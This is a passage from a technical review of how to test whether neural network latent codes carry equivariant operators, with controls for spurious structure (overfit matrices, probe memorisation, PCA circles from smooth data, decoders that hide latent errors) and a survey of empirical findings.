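When a code has many possible values, its estimated mutual information can be high by chance. When Schlesinger and colleagues used the full output of the Laplacian, the 65,536 images gave 45,707 different outputs. Even after they randomly re-paired the original and transformed images, the estimate was 14.4 bits, because most outputs occurred only once or twice and so each seemed to predict its partner. They therefore coarsened the outputs to 486 values, which reduced this chance level to 0.8 bits.

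For the continuous codes of real networks, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity. Let $K$ be the table of dot products between the codes of all pairs of inputs, after subtracting the mean code, and let $K'$ be the same table for the transformed inputs. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}'^{\,2}}}.$$

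CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables of dot products. If the latent operator is a rotation or reflection, it preserves every dot product, so the tables are identical and CKA is 1. A CKA below 1 rules out exact equivariance with a rotation or reflection as the latent operator.

A low CKA does not rule out an exact latent operation by some other matrix. The codes $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ for the four orientations of an image have a CKA of 1 under a quarter turn. If the first coordinate is stretched by a factor of three, the matrix that takes $(p, q)$ to $(-3q,\, p/3)$ is an exact latent quarter turn, but CKA falls to $72/328$, or about 0.22. A CKA of 1 shows only that some rotation or reflection, perhaps with a change of scale, links the tested codes. That rotation could be the identity, which would make the code invariant. *What Affects Learned Equivariance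 in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measures invariant features and groups of equivariant features separately.

The tests can disagree widely, as they do on the code with squared terms described earlier, which has an NMI of 1 although fitted linear maps describe it poorly. A test that assumed the identity as the operator barely distinguished this code from a Sobel version that is not equivariant, with errors of 1.36 and 1.40. The fitted maps at least ranked the two codes correctly, and CKA separated them clearly, at 0.74 and 0.007. The large residuals of the fitted maps are informative if the question is whether a matrix can perform the operation, because no such matrix exists for this code. Schlesinger and colleagues instead regard these residuals as a failure of the method.

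Schlesinger and colleagues also compared CKA with a version of the Lie derivative error that is divided by the size of the codes, using networks that process sets of points in the plane. A lower error should mean closer equivariance to rotation.

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary, trained on rotated data | 0.370 | 0.009 |
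| Ordinary, trained without rotations | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative ranked the exactly equivariant network last because the test assumed the wrong latent operator. It ranked the untrained network first because that network's codes were nearly constant, so any change was small relative to their length. The code $(100, \cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ has the same problem, which CKA avoids by subtracting the mean code.

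CKA can barely change when the raw equivariance error rises. In an equivariant network with a known latent operator, Schlesinger and colleagues caused aliasing by keeping only some of the pixels in a layer's output. The relative equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, and blurring before discarding pixels reduced it to 0.153. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout, because aliasing changed every code a little but hardly affected which codes were similar.

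## How structure can be only apparent, and the controls that show it

A good score or a neat picture can come from the test rather than from the latent codes. The usual causes are too few examples, operators with a built-in form, powerful probes or decoders, and smooth data, and each needs its own control.

### Matrices that fit anything

Suppose we want a matrix $A$ that maps each of $n$ codes to a target. Put the codes, each with $k$ numbers, in the columns of $Z$ and the targets in the columns of $T$. If the codes are linearly independent, which requires $n \le k$, then

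$$A = T(Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top \quad\text{gives}\quad AZ = T,$$

whatever $T$ contains. The fit is just as exact for random numbers as for the codes of rotated images. With more codes than dimensions, the fit is no longer exact but still looks too good. If codes and targets are unrelated Gaussian vectors, the fitted matrix accounts on average for a fraction $k/n$ of the variation in the targets. With codes of 512 numbers and 1,024 pairs, that is half.

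Testing a probe on data it was not trained on can show when structure is only apparent. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to read years from word vectors, giving the probe more and more of the vectors' principal components. When the number of components reached the number of training examples, the training error vanished and the test error peaked.

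The new data should include new objects, because new images of the same objects can be too easy a test. Suppose each object's four orientations have the codes $z, z', -z, -z'$, in a plane that no other object uses. A code of 512 numbers has room for 256 such planes. We fit a matrix to the first three quarter turns of every object and hold out the last, from $-z'$ to $z$. The fitted matrix sends $z'$ to $-z$, so, being linear, it also sends $-z'$ to $z$, and the held-out error is zero. But the fit doesn't constrain what the matrix does to a new object with its own plane, so the result there is arbitrary.

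A second control is to pair each original code with the transformed code of a different image, then refit and retest. Schlesinger and colleagues did this for their code with squared terms, and the residual of the best linear map rose from about 0.7 to 1.0. The increase shows that the two sets of codes are related, but not that a matrix can perform the operation.

Beating a control with shuffled pairs is weak evidence of structure. An object's code is often closer to the code of its own rotated version than to that of another object, so even leaving the code unchanged can beat this control. A stricter control keeps each object's codes together and shuffles only the angles.

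### Operators that compose by construction

Operators $\exp(tL)$ built from a single matrix $L$ compose automatically, even if $L$ is random. Their composition defect is therefore zero before training starts, and measuring it only tests numerical accuracy.

The chain error is more informative because it uses the codes of inputs that were actually transformed. The test should include angles absent from training, because several generators can agree on all the training angles. Suppose the training data contain only multiples of 30 degrees. One generator turns a latent pair by 1 degree for every degree the object turns, and another turns it by 13. For a 30-degree turn they give $R(30)$ and $R(390)$, which are the same matrix, and they also agree on every other multiple of 30 degrees. For a 15-degree turn they give $R(15)$ and $R(195)$, which differ by a 180-degree rotation.

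Sun also separates two tests that are easy to confuse. In one, the operator starts from a fixed code and predicts the codes at other angles, while in the other, which is harder, it starts from codes that weren't used to fit it. Sun fitted a single matrix to codes from half the hues and found a large error on the other half. Sun attributes this error to the content of the images, which changed how hue affected the code.

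When a group has several generators, it is important to test new combinations of them as well as new angles. Dinh and Deny, for example, trained on horizontal and vertical shifts separately and then tested the two combined.

### Probes that learn the property themselves

A probe with enough capacity can extract any property computable from the input, provided the code has lost no information. This is a particular problem for autoencoders because, if the reconstructions are good, a large probe could in principle rebuild the image from the code and work out the angle from the pixels. Its accuracy would then be little evidence of how the code is organised.

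Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, out of 45 possible labels. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one random label, used wherever the word occurred. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

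| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one can memorise nearly everything. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not help here, while a much smaller hidden layer did.

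Two codes can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Later work questioned what the difference measures. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) replaces accuracy with cross-entropy, the average number of bits a probe needs per label. If the control labels are independent of the codes, the control task's cross-entropy minus the real task's is

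$$\big[H(c) - H(T)\big] + I(T;Z) + \big[\mathrm{KL}_c - \mathrm{KL}_T\big].$$

Here $T$ is the real label, $c$ the control label and $Z$ the code. The middle term is the information the code contains about the real label. The first bracket doesn't depend on the probe, and the last is small if the probe's predictions are equally far from the best possible ones on both tasks.

It is doubtful that the control labels in Hewitt and Liang's design are independent of the codes, because each label depends on the word and the codes contain the word's identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found evidence of this with a method that probes a language model through prompts. Its accuracy on random labels was 74.5 per cent, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. But the accuracy on random labels fell when the language model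 was random, so it depended on the codes as well as the probe.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to describe a property's labels to someone who already has the codes. A property that is hard for a probe to learn gets a long description, even if the probe's final accuracy is high. To apply this to an autoencoder, one can train identical probes on the latent codes and on the raw pixels. If the codes make a property such as rotation easier to read, the probe trained on them should need fewer examples or give a shorter description of the labels.

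A control should also target the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal vector of a language model into another run would lead to the right answer. Vectors from early in the model's written reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main comparison did better on the true labels. Similarly, rotating a square image by 30 degrees leaves blank corners, and a probe could read the angle from those corners alone. Cropping every image to a circle removes that clue.

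Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a property is readable, not that a latent operator exists. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a transformer were 93.8 per cent accurate on a task involving $S_3$, the group of permutations of three items, which has the same structure as $D_3$. Accuracy was about 18 per cent after the researchers shuffled the labels across sequences. If a linear probe fails, this shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network, as *Excess Separability* (2026) notes.

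### Circles from smooth data

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often plot codes along the first two directions. Smooth data produce circles and waves in these plots even without an underlying rotation, so a circle alone is not enough to show one.

Take $n$ codes in a closed sequence, with their mean subtracted, and suppose that the dot product of codes $i$ and $j$ is $c(i-j)$, which depends only on the gap between them around the loop. The coordinates in a PCA plot are eigenvectors of the table of dot products. For every whole number $m$,

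$$\sum_j c(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi mj}{n} = \lambda_m\cos\frac{2\pi mi}{n}, \qquad \lambda_m = \sum_d c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi md}{n},$$

and the same equation holds with sines in place of the other cosines on the left and right, with the same $\lambda_m$. The waves therefore come in pairs of equal variance. If neighbouring codes are similar, the slowest pair usually has the largest variance, and plotting it gives a circle.

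A random walk that must return to its starting point satisfies this condition on average. In a high-dimensional space, it therefore appears as a circle, although every step is random and no operation links one point to the next. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed walks that need not return. Principal component $k$ of such a walk follows $\cos(\pi kt/n)$ at step $t$ of $n$ and accounts for a fraction $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, or 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. Plotting these two components against each other gives a smooth arch. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted curves.

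Shinn (2023) named such patterns "phantom oscillations" in a study of recordings from neuroscience. As Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, PCA yields oscillating components when the signals are smooth, or when they are shifted copies of one another, even if nothing oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) shows how shifts do this. Suppose every neuron produces the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but neuron $i$ has a strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

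$$a_iz(t+\tau_i) \approx a_iz(t) + a_i\tau_iz'(t).$$

The second term adds a component shaped like the slope of the bell, which rises and then falls below zero like a wave. Dyer and Kording add that jPCA, a method for finding rotations, can also find them where none exist.

In language models, the symmetry can come from the data. Karkada and colleagues show that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and they derive the circle of months in word vectors from this. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other groups. If the co-occurrence statistics are invariant under a group, the word vectors consist of entries of its irreducible representations. The geometry is real in these cases, but it is not evidence that the network moves from one month to the next by multiplying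 by a matrix. Such a matrix is also easy to find afterwards, because some matrix will map 12 linearly independent vectors to any 12 targets, and there is no second set of months on which to test it.

The codes for images of a turning object are almost guaranteed to form a closed loop, because the images form a loop and a continuous encoder preserves it. Shuffling the angles is too weak a control, because it destroys smoothness along with any algebraic structure. A better control is to generate random closed curves as smooth as the real ones and analyse them the same way. If a single operator fits the codes of many objects, including new ones, but fits the random curves much worse, smoothness alone does not explain the result.

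### Decoders that hide latent errors

Suppose the latent quarter turn is $R(95)$, a rotation by 95 degrees instead of 90, and the decoder can draw an object in only four orientations, choosing the nearest. The decoded image is still correct after eight uses of the operator, even though the code is then 40 degrees off. After ten uses the code is 50 degrees off, and the decoder draws the wrong orientation. If the model decodes and re-encodes the image after every step, the error never builds up, because re-encoding returns the code to an exact orientation.

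A decoder can also do the work that the latent operator seems to do. Let the code be $(w, p)$, where $w$ describes the image and $p$ is a pair of numbers that the encoder always sets to $(1, 0)$. The latent operator multiplies $p$ by $R(a)$ and leaves $w$ alone. The decoder draws the image described by $w$ and then turns it by the angle of $p$. The decoded images are perfect and the operators compose exactly, but the latent code has only gained an instruction to turn the picture. If $w'$ describes the turned image, the two routes end at

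$$\rho(a)E(x) = (w, (\cos a, \sin a)) \quad\text{and}\quad E(ax) = (w', (1, 0)).$$

A training loss that compares only decoded images allows this solution. The latent equivariance error reveals it, because applying the operator gives a larger error than leaving the code unchanged. Another control is to train the decoder only on codes from the encoder, freeze it, and then test the operator. The pair is always $(1, 0)$ in those codes, so the decoder cannot have learned the instruction.

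### A random operator with the best score

Sun tested a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths but is not fitted to data, on hue rotations. At 15 of 42 sites in the networks, it had the best projection score, a geometric measure of agreement with the real change. Its transfer score was negative at all 15, which means that applying it was worse than leaving the code unchanged. An object detector's output from the altered codes had an agreement score of 0.000 with its output for images that were actually recoloured.

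A short calculation shows how a geometric score can go this wrong. Take a score that measures how far an operator moves a code in the direction of the true movement, where 1 is the full distance. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the codes before and after the operation, both of length 1, and let $Q$ be a random orthogonal matrix. In many dimensions, $Qz$ is nearly perpendicular to both codes, so

$$\frac{(Qz - z)\cdot(z'-z)}{\lVert z'-z\rVert^2} \approx \frac{1 - z\cdot z'}{2 - 2\,z\cdot z'} = \frac12.$$

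A fitted operator that moves each code 40 per cent of the way to its target, in the right direction, scores only 0.4. Its transfer score, measured on the codes themselves, is also 0.4. If the true movement is 30 degrees, the random operator's error is 1.41, while leaving the codes unchanged gives an error of 0.52, so the random operator's transfer score is $1 - 1.41/0.52 \approx -1.7$.

The projection score is useful for comparing operators of the same type, where Sun found that it had a correlation of 0.93 with transfer. It fails for comparisons between very different operators, so every such comparison should include a random operator.

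### Controls and a test protocol

| How a result can mislead | Control |
|---|---|
| A matrix fits a small set of codes exactly | Test on new objects; refit on shuffled pairs |
| Operators compose by construction | Compare chains with codes of really transformed inputs, at new angles and in new combinations |
| A probe memorises or computes the property | Use control labels that match the likely shortcut; train the same probe on raw inputs |
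| Smooth data produce a circle | Analyse random curves of equal smoothness; fit one operator to many objects |
| The decoder corrects or performs the operation | Measure the latent error; freeze a decoder trained without the operator |
| A geometric score favours a bad operator | Include a random orthogonal operator; measure the effect on outputs |

The order of the tests matters, because some choices are no longer fair after one has seen the results:

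1. Name the operation and the group. Check that the operation is defined for every input, since a multicoloured object, for example, has no single hue to rotate. Check also that it changes the output one intends to measure.
2. Set aside objects, angles and combinations of operations before fitting anything.
3. Fit the operator, or fix it in advance. Prepare the comparisons: no change, a random orthogonal matrix and an operator fitted to shuffled pairs.
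4. Measure the equivariance error on the new objects as a fraction of the no-op error.
5. Apply chains of operators without re-encoding, and compare them with the codes of really transformed inputs. Report the composition defect separately.
6. Pass the results to a frozen decoder or to the rest of the network, and compare the outputs with those for the real operation. Report the reconstruction error as well.
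7. Check that the codes distinguish the operations, because a constant code passes many of the earlier tests.
8. Repeat everything with new random seeds and with an untrained encoder.

### What a pass would establish

If an encoder passes, its latent operators approximate the named operation to a measured accuracy on new inputs of the kind tested. If the operators are matrices, the structure is also linear. Passing doesn't show that the operators work on other kinds of input or that single coordinates have a meaning. An encoder can fail because the operators were fitted poorly or were the wrong type, so failing doesn't prove that no latent operator exists.

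Passing such a test also would not show that a network uses the structure in its own computations. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, studied this in a small network that takes in numbers from 1 to 1,000 and outputs the largest so far. The numbers' vectors lay along a curve, and a linear probe explained 98 per cent of the variance in their values. But the probe's weights were poorly aligned (cosine 0.22) with the main direction of the curve, which the network used to compare numbers.

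The researchers showed this by replacing parts of one number's vector with those of a larger number. Replacing the part along the main direction made the network treat the number as larger at 40 per cent of the relevant positions, but changed the number it reported at fewer than 1 per cent. Replacing everything else changed the reported number at 92 per cent of positions and the comparison at fewer than 3 per cent. The network used different parts of the curve to compare numbers and to report them, which had not been evident from the shape of the curve or the accuracy of the probe.

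## Structure found in networks that were not trained to have it

Most networks are trained only to compress, classify or predict, and their loss has no term that encourages latent operators. If applying an operation to the data still amounts to multiplying their latent codes by a matrix, that structure must come from the data, the architecture or the task.

### Ordinary variational autoencoders

In *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, Painter, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2020) found no linear symmetry-based disentanglement in standard variational autoencoders, and concluded that the loss must be changed to produce it. Models trained without labels also have poor $D_{\text{LSBD}}$ scores, which supports this conclusion.

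Sanz (2025), in *Learning symmetries in datasets*, asked an easier question: how many latent numbers does such a model use when its data have a known symmetry? If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and spread that the encoder outputs for latent number $j$, the relevance of that number is

$$\rho_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \mu_j \text{ over the dataset}}{\text{average of } \sigma_j}.$$

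An unused number has nearly the same mean for every input, so its relevance is close to zero.

The first data were 10,000 points $(x_1, x_2)$ that either filled a square or lay on a circle, and the models had four latent variables. Across 20 training runs, two variables were relevant for the square. For the circle, one was much more relevant than the others. Sanz concludes that the model had encoded the circle as a one-dimensional curve and that the dominant variable gives the position along it.

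As described earlier, a single number cannot encode the angle around a circle without a jump. Sanz's plots of the codes suggest instead that the most relevant number was proportional to $x_1$, which is the same at the top and bottom of the circle, and that the second followed $x_2$. A rotation of the data then acts on the two numbers together as a matrix. But a rotation already acts on the inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ as a matrix, so the encoder only had to preserve them.

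The second dataset came from simulated collisions of an electron and a positron that produce a muon and an antimuon with opposite momenta, so three of the six momentum components determine the other three. The model used three of its six latent numbers, and each followed a difference between the two particles' momenta. Sanz takes three as the true number of degrees of freedom, but the collisions all had the same energy, which fixes the length of each momentum and leaves only its direction free. A direction has two degrees of freedom, although a continuous code for all directions needs three numbers. Principal component analysis would also have found three, because the momenta add up to zero, which is a linear constraint.

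Using fewer latent dimensions therefore does not show a group action. Points on an irregular curve with no symmetry need few latent dimensions, while points that fill a disc still need two despite its full rotational symmetry. The relevance measure also involves no latent operator, so it can't test whether one exists. Sanz (2026) accepts much of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Symmetries*, treating such patterns as evidence of structure caused by symmetry but not as proof of a particular group action, and noting that no theorem guarantees them.

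### One matrix for each generator

In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) fitted latent operators directly. They studied five networks: a convolutional and a fully connected autoencoder for images of simple shapes, a vision transformer trained on photographs, and two large networks for galaxies and blood cells. The two autoencoders' training data included rotated images, but their loss did not require latent operators.

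Let $\psi(x)$ be the code of image $x$ and $g$ a quarter turn. For $C_4$, Erdogan and Lucic chose one matrix $M$ to minimise the average of

$$\lVert \psi(g^p x) - M^p\psi(x)\rVert^2, \qquad p = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

The same matrix has to work for one, two, three and four turns, so the fit is also better when the matrix composes correctly. For $D_4$, which adds reflections, they fitted a second matrix. They report $R^2$, the fraction of the variance in the transformed codes that the prediction explains, and compare it with the $R^2$ of a baseline, the identity matrix, which leaves the codes unchanged. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the squared error of the fitted matrices as a percentage of the identity's.

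| Network | Group | $R^2$, fitted | $R^2$, identity | Error remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder | $C_4$ | 0.993 | 0.176 | 1 |
| | $D_4$ | 0.973 | 0.200 | 3 |
| Fully connected autoencoder | $C_4$ | 0.998 | 0.668 | 1 |
| | $D_4$ | 0.972 | 0.686 | 9 |
| Vision transformer | $C_4$ | 0.981 | 0.950 | 38 |
| | $D_4$ | 0.984 | 0.950 | 32 |
| Galaxy network | $C_4$ | 0.942 | 0.908 | 63 |
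| | $D_4$ | 0.951 | 0.921 | 62 |
| Blood cell network | $C_4$ | 0.883 | 0.777 | 52 |
| | $D_4$ | 0.888 | 0.806 | 58 |

Erdogan and Lucic write that for the first three networks, the fitted matrices explain more than 97 per cent of the variance from rotating the input. That figure is about right for $C_4$ and the autoencoders. For the vision transformer, leaving the code unchanged already explains 95 per cent, and the matrices remove only about two thirds of the remaining error. For galaxies, they remove less than 40 per cent.

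The excellent fit for the autoencoders may be due more to the simplicity of the images than to training. Each image has one of eight shapes in each quadrant, which allows 112 combinations of shape, orientation and quadrant. The convolutional encoder's early layers process only small patches and its last step is linear, so the code of an image is roughly a sum of four vectors, one for each quadrant. A quarter turn replaces each of these with another of the 112 possible vectors. Because the code has 256 numbers, all 112 vectors can be linearly independent. If they are, a single matrix can make all the replacements exactly, however the vectors are arranged. Testing an untrained encoder or new shapes would help show what training contributed, but Erdogan and Lucic report neither test.

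### Sparse autoencoders that allow for rotation

A sparse autoencoder writes the internal vector of another network as a sum of feature vectors $D_i$ with strengths $z_i$, most of which are zero. Ordinary ones may need a separate feature for each orientation of the same object. Erdogan and Lucic assume instead that an operation moves the feature vectors and leaves their strengths alone:

$$\psi(gx) = \sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)D_i.$$

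One method trains a sparse autoencoder to give approximately the same output for every rotated version of an image, then applies $M^p$ to restore the orientation.

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the new autoencoders on artificial vectors of 16 numbers, built from 8 to 32 known features and a known matrix with $M^4 = I$. The new autoencoders reconstructed the vectors less accurately than ordinary sparse autoencoders. But as the number of features grew, they were better at recovering the true feature vectors and detecting which features were present. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders lower their reconstruction error by using features that match none of the true ones.

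Results on real networks were less uniform. The new method tended to reconstruct the codes of the two shape autoencoders better than ordinary sparse autoencoders did, but the codes of the other three networks worse. Probes trained on its output usually answered questions about the images more accurately. In one comparison that included reflections, the score for detecting a shape rose only from 0.84 to 0.86 out of 1, while the score for detecting it in a particular orientation rose from 0.55 to at least 0.82. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with four times as many features did best on the shape's position, scoring 0.64 against 0.60.

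The large gain for orientation may be partly artificial. Applying $M^p$ requires knowing $p$, the number of turns, and the paper describes no way to infer it from the code, so the probe may have received the orientation from outside the network. The tests on galaxy types and blood cell types avoid this problem, because the labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the feature strengths. The new method also did better on these tests, although in most cases it reconstructed the codes less accurately. This is good evidence that reconstruction error is a poor guide to how useful the features are.

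### The hue circle

Sun measured what happens inside frozen vision networks when an object changes colour. As the hue angle $\theta$ goes through a full circle, the code of a rendered shape follows a closed loop. After subtracting the mean code, one can write the loop as a sum of waves,

$$v(\theta) = \sum_{k\ge1}\,(a_k\cos k\theta + b_k\sin k\theta),$$

where $\lVert a_k\rVert^2 + \lVert b_k\rVert^2$ is the energy of harmonic $k$. The first two harmonics held 84 to 88 per cent of the energy for every shape. The vectors $a_k$ and $b_k$ span a plane, and for these two harmonics the planes of different shapes nearly coincided, with a cosine of at least 0.96.

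Concentration in low harmonics is weak evidence by itself, because smooth data produce it even without a latent operator. The shared planes are more informative, because they would allow one set of rotations to apply to many shapes.

Much of this order is already in the input. In the standard hue–saturation–value scheme, a pixel's red brightness is constant over 120 degrees of hue, falls steadily over the next 60, is constant over another 120 and rises over the last 60. The first harmonic contains 95 per cent of this curve's energy. Green and blue follow the same curve, shifted by 120 degrees. The raw colour values therefore nearly trace a circle before any network processes them.

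An untrained network preserved this order better than a trained one, scoring 0.976 against 0.868 on Sun's measure of how purely the codes keep the shape of the loop. This comparison used only one random seed for each condition. A separate measure of how well the phases of different shapes agree was 0.9997 for the input pixels, and in a trained network it fell from 0.971 in an early layer to 0.906 in a late one. Sun concludes that the organisation comes largely from the input and the architecture, and that training selects from it and rearranges it.

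An inherited latent operator is still real and can be used to recolour an object in latent space. But a tidy hue circle is not evidence that a network has learned a concept of hue. Showing that training created the structure requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one and with the raw input. Operations such as turning a solid object would give stronger evidence, because they have no pixel-level matrix for the codes to inherit.

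A tidy loop also does not guarantee that a single rule moves codes along it. Sun fitted several types of operator, each with one fixed form for the whole hue circle, and tested them on starting points not used in the fit. At five places in the networks, the best of them did worse than leaving the code unchanged. Sun then divided the circle into 40-degree segments, estimated the current hue from the code and applied an operator fitted to the segment containing that hue. This did 1.6 to 16 times better than leaving the code unchanged.

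### Less transfer in deeper layers

A matrix fitted to one particular change can still work fairly well. Sun fitted such matrices at four depths in networks that processed real photographs. The table gives their transfer scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Network and operation | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, hue | 0.602 | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.099 |
| ConvNeXt-T, hue | 0.707 | 0.658 | 0.401 | 0.149 |
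| ViT-B/16, hue | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.207 | 0.000 |
| DINOv2-B/14, hue | 0.585 | 0.391 | 0.103 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50, blur | 0.515 | 0.471 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| ConvNeXt-T, blur | 0.540 | 0.553 | 0.345 | 0.137 |
| ViT-B/16, blur | 0.497 | 0.271 | 0.114 | 0.000 |
| DINOv2-B/14, blur | 0.134 | 0.049 | −0.397 | 0.000 |

Transfer clearly falls with depth, even without the zeros for the two transformers (ViT and DINOv2). Those zeros come from the unreachable last blocks mentioned earlier.

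Sun attributes the fall to units switching on and off, which makes the network apply a different linear rule in each region of its input space. If an operation moves inputs between many regions, one matrix has to satisfy many rules at once. In ResNet-50, the share of the visible change that came from units switching rose from 0.220 in the second layer to 0.627 in the fourth for hue, and from 0.252 to 0.516 for blur.

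The results also depend on what is read from the code. Sun measured how much of each change two probes detected, one aligned with hue and one with fine detail. The share of hue rotation detected by the hue probe declined with depth in three of four networks, and the share of blur detected by the fine-detail probe declined with depth in all four. Neither probe showed a consistent decline for the other operation, so the declines do not reflect a general loss of structure in deep layers.

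### Physics models that learn to respect rotation

Some physics models have no built-in symmetry and learn it from randomly rotated training examples. Their loss does not constrain their internal codes, but the task rewards outputs that transform correctly. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studies PET, a transformer that predicts the energy, forces and stress in a group of atoms. Rotating the atoms should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces.

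They measured the equivariance error of an output $f$ much as $D_{\text{LSBD}}$ does, by the scatter that remains after undoing each rotation:

$$A(f,x)^2 = \big\langle \lVert f(gx)\rVert^2\big\rangle - \big\lVert\big\langle \rho(g)^{-1}f(gx)\big\rangle\big\rVert^2,$$

where the angle brackets are averages over all rotations and reflections $g$. In the trained model, the median ratio of this error to the ordinary prediction error was 10 per cent for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress.

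The internal codes have no prescribed operator, so Domina and colleagues used characters to divide a code's average squared length among the irreducible representations of the group. Order 0 contains quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, order 1 contains vectors, and higher orders vary more rapidly with rotation. In the untrained model, order 0 dominated the outputs. After about 20 passes through the data, the force predictions switched quite suddenly from order 0 to order 1. Training also produced higher orders inside the network, especially in vectors that describe pairs of atoms.

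This division is a counterpart of Sun's harmonics and has the same limitation. It exists for any code with finite average squared length over the group, whether or not a latent operator exists. For example, the earlier code $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta)$ consists entirely of the first two harmonics, but for most rotations no matrix reproduces the rotation's effect on the code.

A low equivariance error can also mean that a model has learned nothing. When Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a quantity of order 8, taken from electron densities, the equivariance error fell while the prediction error stayed flat for 2,000 passes. The model had learned to output values close to zero. Its inputs were distances and directions, which contain only orders 0 and 1. Supplying inputs up to order 2 did not help, but the model learned the task when given inputs up to order 4 or 8. The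 structure that emerged depended heavily on what was easy to build from the inputs.

Domina and colleagues found a simpler structure in a masked autoencoder for particle tracks, which learns by filling in hidden parts of its input. They analysed a version that classifies each point of a track and was also trained on random rotations. Its encoder's codes were mostly of order 0, and successive blocks weakened the higher orders. The classification rarely changed when the track was rotated, and most exceptions were fine details that the model classified unreliably anyway.

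### Single and combined symmetries in transformers

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues compared how easily a small transformer learns to ignore different operations on a set of points in space. They trained it to classify shapes from a limited number of transformed copies of each. On a standard collection of ten object types, the model needed few copies to learn to ignore shifts or changes of size, and more for rotations and reflections. Combinations, such as a rotation with a shift, were harder than single operations. In a test with artificial shapes, operations that distort angles were the hardest, and remained so even with many more copies.

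When a model is only approximately invariant to shifts and to rotations, the errors can add up when both are applied, much as they do along a chain of latent operators. The rotation error may also be larger for shifted objects if the model was trained only on rotations of centred ones. The experiment trained the model on combined operations from the start, so it shows that the larger groups are harder to learn from a limited number of examples. It did not test whether errors add up in this way.

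For rotation, part of the explanation lies in the architecture. A transformer decides how strongly two points $x_i$ and $x_j$ (written as rows) influence each other from a score proportional to $x_iBx_j^\top$, where $B$ is a learned matrix. If $B$ is a multiple of the identity, a rotation $R$ has no effect on the score, because

$$(x_iR)(x_jR)^\top = x_iRR^\top x_j^\top = x_ix_j^\top.$$

Santos-Escriche and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough, because only differences between scores matter. In a model trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, rotating new objects hardly changed the pattern of influence between points. The model learned this invariance through an identifiable mechanism, but the latent operator for an invariant quantity is only the identity.

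### Circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one dimension. They found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, though neither model was trained to do so. The statistics of text can produce such circles, so the researchers also tested whether models use them. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and changed the part of the internal vector that gives the position on the circle. The answers tended to change accordingly. This is evidence that the models use the circle in their calculations, but it does not show that they add days by multiplying by a rotation matrix.

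An ordinary sparse autoencoder has to describe a circle with several separate features, because each feature responds to a single direction. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use features that can cover a whole plane. The strength of feature $i$ is

$$z_i = x^\top W_i x,$$

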